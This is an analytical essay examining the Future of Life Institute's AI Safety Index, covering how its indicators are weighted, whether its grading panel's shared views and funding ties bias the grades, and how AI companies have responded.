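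Only one of the domain's four indicators, Existential Safety Strategy, depends heavily on how someone sees the future. FLI starts from "the short timelines to AGI and the magnitude of the risk". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. Under this indicator, a company would ideally have a detailed plan that is very likely to solve the problem of controlling such systems, with clear criteria for halting development. The plan would also explain how to stop insiders from using superintelligence to seize political power, and how to share the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment. FLI also looked for a quantitative safety plan and found none at any of the nine companies.

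The other three indicators cover monitoring of AI systems inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers. A panelist who thinks superintelligence is a century away could still value all three. Some of the evidence is a simple count. FLI lists 46 relevant research publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, but none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

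The case for the strategy indicator is strongest at the labs that say they are building superintelligence and that it could be catastrophic. Asking OpenAI for a plan holds it to its own statements. Tegmark made this argument about the winter edition to Tech Brew (2025), saying that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" that companies were pursuing superintelligence without a plan to manage it. The argument doesn't work for Mistral, because the indicator measures its preparation for a danger that its chief executive doesn't think is real. FLI begins its definition by saying that the assessed companies aim to develop AGI or superintelligence, yet the grading sheets quote Mensch as saying that he doesn't believe in AGI.

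### Every safety index takes a view

FLI's best defense is that any safety index has to take some view of what safety is. A rater who leaves out existential risk has judged it too unlikely, too distant or too hard to measure. Giving existential risk a weight of zero would suit Mistral's outlook as much as a weight of one sixth suits FLI's. Even a rater who graded companies only on whether they obey the law would be adopting the legislators' view.

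Two companies with identical practices but opposite opinions about FLI's causes should get the same marks on most of the index. A bug bounty or a test for bioweapons capability counts the same whoever runs it, and the 29 items FLI uses to assess whistleblowing policies draw on outside standards, including an ISO standard and an EU directive. The companies' marks would differ by definition on endorsement, and probably on extreme-risk transparency. They would also differ on policy engagement if the companies' opinions led them to lobby in opposite directions, but then their practices would no longer be identical.

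The strategy indicator is harder to classify. A company that doubts superintelligence is possible won't write a plan for controlling it. The missing plan does no harm if the company is right, but the consequences could be enormous if it is wrong. A panelist can reasonably mark the company down without being sure it is wrong, just as a building inspector insists on fire exits in a building that will probably never burn. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence at practically zero would reject the comparison, so the disagreement is about how likely the danger has to be before a company should prepare for it.

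### How many points depend on the contested criteria

Panelists set their own weights within a domain, so nobody outside FLI can say exactly how much an indicator counts. Equal weights give a rough idea. Each of the ten indicators in Information Sharing is then worth a tenth of a sixth, or 1/60, of the total. Moving a company from an F to an A on one of them adds

$$\frac{4.0}{60}\approx 0.07$$

grade points, and doing the same on all four adds about 0.27.

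Near the bottom of the table, a difference of 0.07 points can change a company's rank or grade. Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so either the Statement or the survey could have decided fifth place. xAI scored 0.65, below the 0.7 needed for a D-. In 2026 it didn't return the survey, for the first time since the first edition. If returning it had raised xAI's grade on that indicator from an F to an A, xAI would have scored about 0.72 and received a D-. FLI then could not have reported a failing company from each of the US, China and Europe.

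However, the contested indicators don't explain Mistral's F. Gaining all 0.27 points would have raised its score from 0.33 to 0.60, which is still an F. Mistral got a D- in Information Sharing and failed the other five domains. Even an A in Information Sharing would have raised its overall grade only to a D-.

Existential Safety has more influence because it counts for a sixth of the total. The table shows the summer scores without it. The middle two columns average the published domain letters. These averages match the published scores only roughly, because the letters appear to round down, and they even put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai. The last column avoids most of that error by starting from the published score. If a company's overall score is $S$ and its Existential Safety score is $e$, its average over the other five domains is $(6S-e)/5$. The result is a range because each letter covers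 a range of scores. A D+, for example, means that $e$ is between 1.3 and 1.7.

| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Letters without Existential Safety | Published score without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.80 | 2.85–2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.15–2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.44–1.58 |
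| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.90–1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26–0.40 |

Removing the domain could change the ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied already. Removing Information Sharing as well, including its six uncontested indicators, still leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the same order. A critic who thinks FLI's views put Anthropic first would have to show that those views influenced the remaining four domains.

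The grades depend on whether Existential Safety is included. Without it, Anthropic would get a B-. FLI highlights that no company scored above a C+ and concludes that even the best are far from adequate, but it could not have reported this if it had followed the governance frameworks that leave the subject out. That doesn't make the C+ wrong, since dropping a company's worst domain raises its average, and Existential Safety is every company's worst domain or tied for worst. A reader who shares FLI's concern about superintelligence has good reason to prefer the lower grade, while one who doesn't may find the separate domain grades more useful.

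### Did agreement earn Z.ai anything?

Z.ai's grades are one check on how much agreeing with the rater helped a company. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the Superintelligence Statement, which nobody in the leadership of the other eight companies had done, and Z.ai also answered the survey. The panel still gave it a D in Information Sharing and an F in Existential Safety.

Alibaba Cloud did neither of those things and also got a D in Information Sharing. The two companies' evidence in that domain is otherwise mostly the same. Neither publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) or a specification of how its models should behave, and both must follow the same Chinese rules on reporting incidents. Z.ai has signed a set of voluntary safety commitments that Alibaba Cloud has not, and its leaders have said more about extreme risks. Alibaba Cloud's one advantage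 is in policy engagement, because it helped draft a Chinese standard for labeling AI-generated content.

If the indicators had equal weights, and signing the Statement and answering the survey earned full marks, those two indicators would put Z.ai 0.8 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud within the domain. An A for Alibaba Cloud's policy work and an F for Z.ai's would reduce the lead to 0.4. But both companies got a D, which means they can't be more than 0.3 points apart, so the panelists must have given the signature and the survey less credit than equal weights imply. Some may have reasoned that a chief executive's signature doesn't commit his company. In its account of the domain's results, the Future of Life Institute discusses the labs' positions on legislation at length and mentions neither the Statement nor the survey.

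Policy engagement probably counted for more, since reviewers criticized several labs for it. Even so, the panelists don't seem to have applied the scale literally. FLI describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to safety regulation than Anthropic, yet both received a B-, on a scale where a B company supports most safety initiatives. The two labs may have earned the grade through disclosure, which would mean that a lab can resist regulation and still do fairly well.

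### The promise to pause

FLI's views could also affect grades outside the contested indicators, most likely through its support for pausing AI development, the subject of its 2023 letter. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do, arguing that strict measures adopted by one company alone could be counterproductive. This change comes up in three of the six domains. Reviewers criticized it under Safety Frameworks, and FLI's staff described it on the sheets for Existential Safety and Information Sharing.

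The Future of Life Institute now recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. It reports in the index's conclusion that panelists want companies to honor the promise to pause as a "genuine and unilateral red line". This demand is narrower than the letter's because it applies only when a company reaches a danger threshold it set for itself. It is also stricter in one way, since the panel wants each company to stop even if its rivals continue, whereas the letter asked all the labs to stop together.

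Anthropic made a public promise and withdrew it, which is a good reason to mark it down whatever one thinks of pausing. The Future of Life Institute's release for the 2024 edition described such ratings as essential for "holding firms accountable for their safety commitments". But someone who accepted Anthropic's reasoning might count the broken promise once and consider the new policy an improvement. If counting the broken promise in three domains lowered Anthropic's grade by a third of a letter in each, its overall score fell by about 0.15 points. Without that loss, Anthropic would have scored 2.81, a B-.

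The scores show little sign of a penalty that large. Anthropic made the change between the winter and summer editions, and its score fell by only 0.01. Meta also revised its framework between the two editions, replacing an instruction to stop at its highest danger threshold with one to continue with safeguards, and its score rose by 0.22. Both companies may have offset the retreat with improvements elsewhere. Meta's new framework, for instance, covers loss of control for the first time, and reviewers praised its analysis of threats. But if agreement with FLI about pausing were a major part of the grade, retreating on it should have noticeably lowered at least one of the two scores.

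## Who sits on the grading panels, and does averaging cancel their biases?

FLI staff choose the indicators and the evidence, but seven outside experts assign the grades. For the Summer 2026 edition they were David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. FLI averages their grades, which protects the result against one person's mistakes or grudges, but much less against mistakes the experts share. It therefore matters how they came to be on the panel and how alike they are.

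### Four people have served every time

Eleven people have filled the 28 seats on the Future of Life Institute's four grading panels. Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on all four, filling 16 of the seats. The first panel, in December 2024, also included Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security program at Berkeley. Bengio and Kasirzadeh did not return for the second edition. The *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) lists six panelists for that edition, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT as the only newcomer. Li and Zeng joined that winter. Hadfield-Menell and Newman then left, and Trager joined for Summer 2026.

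| Panelist | Editions | Main work | Ties or positions that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | All four | Machine learning, University of Montreal and Mila | Founded Evitable; initiated a 2023 statement on extinction risk; belongs to an FLI research network |
| Sharon Li | Last two | Reliability of AI models, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Signed the 2023 statement; belongs to the FLI network |
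| Tegan Maharaj | All four | Responsible AI and ecological risk, HEC Montréal and Mila | Belongs to the FLI network |
| Sneha Revanur | All four | President of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation | Encode received an FLI grant |
| Stuart Russell | All four | Computer science, Berkeley | Belongs to the FLI network; FLI grants to organizations he leads; paid witness against OpenAI |
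| Robert Trager | Summer 2026 | International AI governance, Oxford | Advises industry leaders |
| Yi Zeng | Last two | AI research and governance, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Advisory posts in Chinese AI governance |

Five of the seven panelists in the first edition worked at Mila or Berkeley, as did four of six in the second, four of eight in the third and three of seven in the fourth. Krueger has also been an affiliated researcher at Russell's Berkeley center, according to his biography in the Future of Life Institute's winter edition. The panel has become more varied, but four people who have graded together since 2024 still make up more than half of it.

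### Ties to FLI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has made stronger claims over time about avoiding conflicts of interest on its grading panels. In 2024 it said it had sought panelists mainly from academia rather than industry "to reduce potential conflicts of interest". Its first panel included Kasirzadeh, a former visiting researcher at Google, so a past tie to a graded company evidently did not rule someone out. By 2026 FLI was citing the "absence of conflicts of interest" as a reason for choosing its panelists, but it still had not defined a conflict.

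Four of the seven had a connection to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) before it published any index. The faculty list of FLI's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a network of researchers who want AI to remain safe, includes Krueger, Li, Maharaj and Russell, and all four were already on it in April 2024. FLI invites professors to apply for membership if they want funding for graduate students or postdocs. Members can also attend meetings and apply for travel support, according to FLI's *Grant programs*.

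Membership in the network doesn't show that any of the four took FLI's money. The network has more than 60 faculty members, and an organization looking for professors who work on AI safety would have trouble avoiding them. But FLI found most of its panel among people who had already joined a community organized around FLI's main concern.

FLI gave Revanur's group, Encode, $250,000 in general support, which a recipient can spend as it sees fit, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025). It also gave $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which Russell has led as president, according to the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025). A page of the same name from 2026 records another $1.95 million. The two IASEAI grants total $3.8 million, about ten times the $365,000 that FLI gave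 for work with Russell's Berkeley center. Encode and IASEAI received two of the six institutional grants listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants*.

Two of the four permanent panelists lead organizations that FLI helps fund, but the funding gives neither of them a reason to favor a particular company.

### Ties to the companies

Russell has a recent financial tie involving two graded companies. In early May 2026 he testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers hired him as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that he was the only expert Musk's side called to discuss AI technology. Musk was seeking damages and Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI's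 board, and his own company, xAI, competes with OpenAI. FLI sent Russell and the other panelists the grading sheets on June 3, about a month after his testimony.

On the stand, Russell described dangers of AI in general, including discrimination, job losses and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also warned that a "winner take all" race between companies was itself a threat. He had made similar arguments for years, so there is little reason to think the fee changed his opinions. Even so, the owner of one graded company was paying him to help in a case against another, which is what most people mean by a conflict of interest. FLI doesn't say whether he stood aside from grading OpenAI and xAI, and it keeps individual grades confidential.

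Averaging limits how much Russell could have biased the scores. If all seven panelists graded every domain and Russell marked OpenAI a full letter too low each time, OpenAI's overall score would be 1/7 of a point (0.14) too low. Correcting this would raise its score from 2.28 to 2.42 and its grade from a C to a C+, but it would still rank second. If only four people graded each domain, the correction would be 0.25 points, and OpenAI would still rank second. If Russell also marked xAI a full letter too high, correcting that with seven graders would lower xAI's score from 0.65 to 0.51, which is still an F.

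Less is known about the other panelists' ties to companies. Trager advises industry leaders, but the Future of Life Institute doesn't name their companies. Revanur's organization has received legal demands from OpenAI, which could leave her with a grievance. Zeng sits on advisory bodies in a country where three of the nine companies are based. He might grade them leniently out of national loyalty, or strictly because he wants them to improve, but the published grades don't show his marks separately.

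### What the panelists believe

At least four of the seven panelists (Krueger, Li, Russell and Zeng) signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Krueger initiated the statement, and the Center for AI Safety published it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the three top-ranked companies, also signed it, but Mistral's chief executive did not. Critics could take the panelists' signatures as proof that the panel had made up its mind, but the signatures do little to distinguish the panelists from the leaders of those three companies.

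Russell signed both the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2023 pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement, which the index gives companies credit for endorsing. In a comment on the first edition, quoted by FLI, he suggested that current AI technology might never support the necessary safety guarantees, "in which case it's really a dead end". A panelist with that view can still see large differences between the labs, but he would struggle to give any of them an A in Existential Safety because they all use the technology he doubts.

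Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous" in the Future of Life Institute's summer edition. He said this alongside the results, so he may have concluded it from the evidence rather than believed it beforehand. The same was true of Russell's comment in 2024, but Russell already held that view when he graded the next three editions.

The panel does vary in other ways. Its members work in the United States, Canada, Britain and China. Most are technical researchers, but Trager studies international institutions and Revanur organizes campaigns. Their concerns also differ. Maharaj's comment for the Future of Life Institute's winter edition was about surveillance, suicide and psychosis among chatbot users, and she did not mention superintelligence.

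Some of the panelists' disagreements appear in the Future of Life Institute's summer findings. One panelist objected that the labs define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". One rejected alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as a main safety strategy, arguing that suicides and cyberattacks may happen because a model is too eager to please its user. Panelists also split over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no public record on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

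None of these disagreements is about whether advanced AI is a serious danger. The findings quote nobody who thinks the danger is exaggerated, and none of the seven panelists is known for that view or for defending the release of powerful open-weight models. The panel also has no current lab employee, nobody based in continental Europe, and no specialist in employment law or mental health, although whistleblowing and self-harm both affect the grades.

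The Future of Life Institute acknowledges as limitations that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that the panel can't cover every relevant field. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also describes the index as "an impartial evaluation". Both can be true if "impartial" means that nobody is trying to help or hurt a particular company, but readers who take it to mean that the panel is neutral about how dangerous AI is will be misled.

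### How averaging works, and where it fails

Averaging removes errors that differ from one panelist to the next. If one is too hard on Meta and another is too easy, their mistakes partly cancel. Let $q$ be the grade a company deserves, $b$ a bias that every panelist shares, and $e_i$ the remaining error of panelist $i$, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The panelist's grade is then $g_i = q + b + e_i$, and the average over $n$ panelists is

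$$\bar g = q + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

If the graders' individual errors are unrelated, the average of those errors shrinks toward zero as the panel grows, but the shared bias $b$ stays the same size. A panel whose members share a bias of half a letter toward harshness produces an average half a letter too low, regardless of its size.

A bias of that size would change the index's main findings. Adding half a point to every company's Summer 2026 score would give Anthropic a B, OpenAI a B- and Google DeepMind a C+. xAI would get a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral would each get a D-, so no company would fail. The ranking of the nine companies would stay the same. The published grades don't show that the panel is half a letter too harsh, but averaging would not have prevented such a bias.

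Errors can also be shared by some panelists and not others, or by all of them to some degree. Two colleagues at Mila may misread a safety framework in the same way because they learned from the same people what a good one looks like. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, $r$, which is 0 when two panelists' errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. If each panelist's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the average is

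$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ fully independent raters would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent raters:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With seven panelists and $r = 0.5$, the denominator is $1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 4$, so the panel is equivalent to 1.75 independent raters. The table gives the result for other panels. Four panelists is a realistic case because not everyone grades every domain, and FLI doesn't publish how many do.

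| Panelists | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 7.00 | 3.18 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| 14 | 14.00 | 3.89 | 1.87 | 1.23 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

When $r$ is 0.5, doubling the panel to fourteen barely helps, and no number of similar panelists is worth more than two independent ones.

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of FLI's panelists are, so the value of 0.5 for $r$ is only an illustration. Measuring $r$ would require knowing the grades the companies deserve. It can't be inferred from agreement among the panelists, since seven people can all give Mistral an F simply because it has published no safety framework.

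The correlation between panelists' errors is probably well above zero, because several panelists share institutions, networks and opinions, and all seven read the same grading sheets. If FLI's staff overlooked a company's policy or described it unfairly, the whole panel would probably make the same error, even if its members were complete strangers.

Changes in the panel's membership provide a rough test of how much the particular graders matter. Between the winter and summer editions, two of eight panelists left and one joined, and none of the top three companies' overall scores moved by more than 0.07 points. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because six people graded both times. In Risk Assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+. Their testing may have fallen behind what the panel expected, or the people who graded that domain may have changed. The Future of Life Institute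 keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow companies over time, but tracking a trend also requires stable graders. New panelists would help reduce shared bias but make the editions harder to compare.

### Would a more varied panel help?

Replacing a few panelists with people whose errors are less correlated would make the average more accurate than adding similar panelists would. If the errors of seven panelists all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the effective number of raters is 1.75. Doubling the panel with similar people raises that to 1.87, while replacing two of the seven with people whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's raises it to about 2.9. Real newcomers wouldn't be completely independent, if only because they would read the same sheets, so the gain would be smaller.

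FLI could borrow from the rules that US advisory bodies have used for decades to deal with this problem. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, treat conflicts of interest and points of view separately when they appoint a committee. They define a conflict as a current interest, usually financial, that the committee's work could directly affect and that could impair a member's objectivity. They normally bar anyone with a conflict, unless they decide that it is unavoidable and disclose it publicly. They usually let people with strong opinions serve and try to balance them with members who think differently, but they don't appoint people so committed to a position that they won't consider evidence against it.

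Under that policy, Krueger's and Revanur's campaigning would count as a point of view and wouldn't disqualify them. Russell's work for Musk's lawyers would probably be a conflict if it was still going on when he graded OpenAI, but it might not be if it had already ended.

FLI says it seeks variety in its panelists' expertise and geography, but it doesn't mention variety of opinion. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on committees that advise the US government, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The law doesn't apply to a private nonprofit such as FLI, but it is a reasonable model for a panel whose grades are meant to inform policymakers.

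Most people who have studied AI risk have settled views on it, so a rule that treats their concern as a bias to be offset could dilute real knowledge. This objection is serious for Existential Safety, where most of the specialists believe the danger is large, but it matters much less for whistleblowing policies, user privacy or watermarks. An employment lawyer could grade a whistleblowing policy without an opinion about superintelligence, and FLI already assigns panelists to domains by expertise.

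Averaging opposed opinions also produces the right answer only when the truth lies between them. Suppose the current panelists have graded correctly, and FLI replaces three of the seven with skeptics who grade a full letter too high. The average rises by 3/7 of a letter, or 0.43 points, all of it error. If the current panel is too harsh, the same change might correct it. FLI would have to decide which case is more likely before choosing the mix, and that decision depends on the question that divides the two groups. Choosing the mix would also give FLI another way to influence the result, since each such replacement would move the overall score by about 0.14 points.

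A demand for balance can give fringe opinions more influence than they deserve. Reserving half the seats for people who think AI could never do serious harm would make that view look far more common among researchers than it is. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 calls for fair balance rather than equal numbers, which leaves open who decides what is fair. A federal appeals court faced that question in 1989, when consumer groups complained that a food safety committee had no consumer advocates. Of the three judges, one thought courts couldn't enforce the requirement at all, one thought the committee satisfied it, and one thought it didn't.

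People from industry would bring knowledge that outsiders lack, such as how a safety test works in practice. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which Trager directs, proposed admitting experts with industry ties to a planned UN panel's working groups, but no more than three per group. The proposal makes sense for a body that summarizes research, but it would be risky for one that grades companies. If three of FLI's seven panelists had ties to Anthropic's competitors and marked Anthropic one letter grade too low throughout, its score would fall by 0.43 points, more than its 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. Having panelists sit out the grading of their own employer wouldn't solve this, because they could still help that employer by marking down its rivals.

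Companies could comment on drafts of the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the science, but they had no influence over its content, according to the UK government. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominate the expert advisory panel, as the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* explains, so the rater doesn't pick its own advisers. The report's rules, which the UK government (2024) summarized, call for it to describe where experts disagree and why, and allow it to record dissenting views, so readers can see disagreement that an average would hide. However, governments have their own interests, and a panel they nominate might be reluctant to fail a company that one of those governments backs.

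FLI could adopt a modest version of the remedy by giving two seats to academics who have no stake in any lab and are skeptical of its position on open-weight models or existential risk. Mistral's complaint that the index penalizes open developers would be harder to sustain if someone who favors open models had also given Mistral an F. FLI may have trouble filling the seats, because skeptics would be lending credibility to an index whose criteria they partly reject, without pay or any control over how FLI presented the results.

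## How have AI companies and their allies answered the grades?

Companies with poor grades have rarely accused the graders of bias in public, though they have an obvious motive to do so. Most have ignored FLI's index or praised their own safety work, and more than half filled in FLI's latest survey. The accusations come mainly from investors, officials and political groups, and most concern lobbying for AI laws rather than the grades.

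### What the companies told reporters

Google DeepMind has replied most often. After *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024) announced the first edition of the index for FLI, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the index reflected some of its safety work but that the company's approach went further. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) then presented the second edition. Google DeepMind told the Guardian that FLI and SaferAI, which published its own ratings the same day as FLI, had not counted all of the company's safety efforts.

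Three companies commented to Reuters on the winter edition (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*). Mistral responded to the Summer 2026 edition in statements to Axios and the news agency AFP, whose story NDTV carried.

| Edition | Company | Reply | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Google DeepMind | Its safety work goes beyond what the index captures | Coverage |
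| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | The ratings leave out some of its safety work | Coverage |
| Winter 2025 | Google DeepMind | It will "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities" | Nothing |
| Winter 2025 | OpenAI | It shares its frameworks and research, and "rigorously" tests its models | Nothing |
| Winter 2025 | xAI | "Legacy media lies" | The press |
| Summer 2026 | Mistral | The approach penalizes open-source work and doesn't suit how it develops models | The framework |

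None of these six replies accuses FLI or its panelists of bias, or identifies a wrong fact or grade. Three dispute the content of the index. Google DeepMind argues in its first two that FLI covers too little, and Mistral argues that FLI measures the wrong things for an open developer. Mistral comes closest to alleging bias, since a framework that penalized open developers might reflect FLI's opinions, but it doesn't make that claim. xAI's reply insults the press, and Kachwala thought it looked automated.

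Google DeepMind is right that the index leaves things out. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges, for example, that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. But the published statements give no example of what FLI missed, so a reader can't judge whether including it would have raised the grade.

The graders give some support to OpenAI's claim about testing. In the summer edition, the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first in Risk Assessment because of its broad tests and its varied work with outside testers. The winter edition's main finding, however, was that no company had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded to that finding with general assurances.

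Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't respond to Reuters. Anthropic had just come first for the third time, but a C+ is poor publicity, particularly when news stories report it beside a D for Existential Safety, as Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) did.

### Does the index penalize open models?

Mistral told Axios that businesses can build whatever safety controls they need into an open model, but that having a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

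The complaint has some merit in the Current Harms domain. One of the nine indicators there is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). Once people run the model on their own computers, the developer can do little to prevent this, and they can also switch off watermarking, which marks AI output so that others can recognize it. Four more indicators are benchmarks, and a benchmark run on the model as released does not measure the effect of controls that a customer adds later. Mistral could also cite the Future of Life Institute, which lists concentration of power among the harms that its benchmarks miss.

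But openness alone can't explain Mistral's F in Current Harms, because other developers of open models did better in that domain. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a C-, ahead of Meta (D-) and xAI (F), whose models are closed. The Future of Life Institute describes Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results as stronger than expected and Mistral's as weak.

It explains the overall F even less. Mistral scored 0.33 and needed 0.7 for a D-. Current Harms counts for a sixth of the total, so Mistral would have needed

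$$6\times(0.70-0.33)=2.22$$

more points in that domain. An F covers anything from 0 to just under 0.7, so its domain score would have had to be between 2.22 and about 2.9, which is somewhere from a C to a B-. The best grade any company got there was Anthropic's B-.

A company can meet most of the indicators in the other five domains however it releases its models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test a model before release. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models, because a developer can't withdraw one after people have downloaded it. Mistral's best argument is that outsiders can examine an open model afterward without asking permission. A panelist could reasonably give some credit for that, but it doesn't replace a test that might have stopped the release.

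The ranking alone doesn't show whether open developers lose points for being open. The four open developers average 0.64 points and the five companies with closed models average 1.78, but all five of those companies are American and none of the open developers is. Tegmark told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that the leaders may also do well because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest, though he declined to speculate. He and Sabina Nong, the FLI researcher who led the evidence-gathering, cautioned against blaming openness, since closed xAI and open DeepSeek both finished near the bottom. xAI's F shows that a closed company can fail, but open developers could still be losing points for being open.

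### Who fills in the survey

Companies have said far more in FLI's survey than to reporters. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, and others cover outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. Because FLI publishes the answers, a company that expects unfair treatment can at least put its own account on record.

The table shows who answered in the last two editions and where each company finished.

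| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered, 1st | Answered, 1st |
| OpenAI | Answered, 2nd | Answered, 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | Answered, 3rd | Answered, 3rd |
| xAI | Answered, 4th | No answer, 7th |
| Z.ai | Answered, 5th | Answered, 5th |
| Meta | No answer, 6th | Answered, 4th |
| DeepSeek | No answer, 7th | No answer, 8th |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer, 8th | No answer, 6th |
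| Mistral | Not graded | No answer, 9th |

Participation has not really fallen. Five companies took part each time, but the number covered rose from eight to nine. Among the eight companies in both editions, Meta started answering and xAI stopped. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described Meta as the only American holdout in the winter, and by the summer xAI was the only one.

Participation was lower in the early editions, and Tegmark told Axios that there was little or no interest at the start. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has described the change confusingly. In its release for the winter edition, Cumming announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". They can't all have been newcomers, because FLI later wrote that xAI's failure to submit was its first since the first edition. Cumming probably meant that no earlier edition had drawn responses from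 as many as five companies.

In both recent editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. The scoring could partly explain this, because credit for returning the survey could by itself have decided fifth place in both the summer and winter editions. In the winter edition, Z.ai finished only 0.02 points ahead of Meta.

Credit for answering the survey can't account for the larger score changes. Meta gained 0.22 points when it began answering, and xAI lost 0.52 when it stopped. Some of the change may come from what the answers contain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which had skipped the survey questions where it could have described one. The two companies' conduct may also have changed, or companies with more to show may be more willing to answer. In each case, the panel sees only that answers are missing.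 FLI acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice.

A company that refuses to answer the survey weakens its own complaint that the index overlooks its work. Tegmark told AFP that FLI had contacted Mistral "many, many times", according to NDTV. An open developer can answer questions about whistleblowing as easily as a closed one, though Mistral may have thought the survey suited its business poorly.

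Answering the survey doesn't mean that a company endorses the index, since it may answer because a refusal would look bad or lower its score. xAI completed the winter survey but replied "Legacy media lies" when a reporter asked about the results, and neither response reliably shows what it thinks of FLI. Still, companies would have little reason to keep answering if they were convinced that the panel would twist their answers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai have answered for two consecutive editions.

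Some companies may also be responding by changing their policies. Tegmark told Kulp that the industry now takes the index more seriously, and cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has an interest in claiming such successes, and new laws also encourage such changes. FLI itself links the fuller safety frameworks that five companies published before the summer edition to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU.

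### The charge of paid alarm

Investors and officials who oppose AI regulation have been much more willing than the companies to question the motives of safety groups. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published a year and a half before FLI issued its first grades, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen divided supporters of AI rules into sincere believers and opportunists who stand to profit. He argued that the public should discount what people employed as AI risk experts say because they are paid to predict doom.

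In October 2025 David Sacks, another venture capitalist and then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a related charge against Anthropic. He posted on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was to blame for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

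The Bull Moose Project adds a claim about funding to the same account, describing a network of donors around Coefficient Giving. The account is partly true, since several major donors did invest in Anthropic, but FLI itself depends very little on Coefficient.

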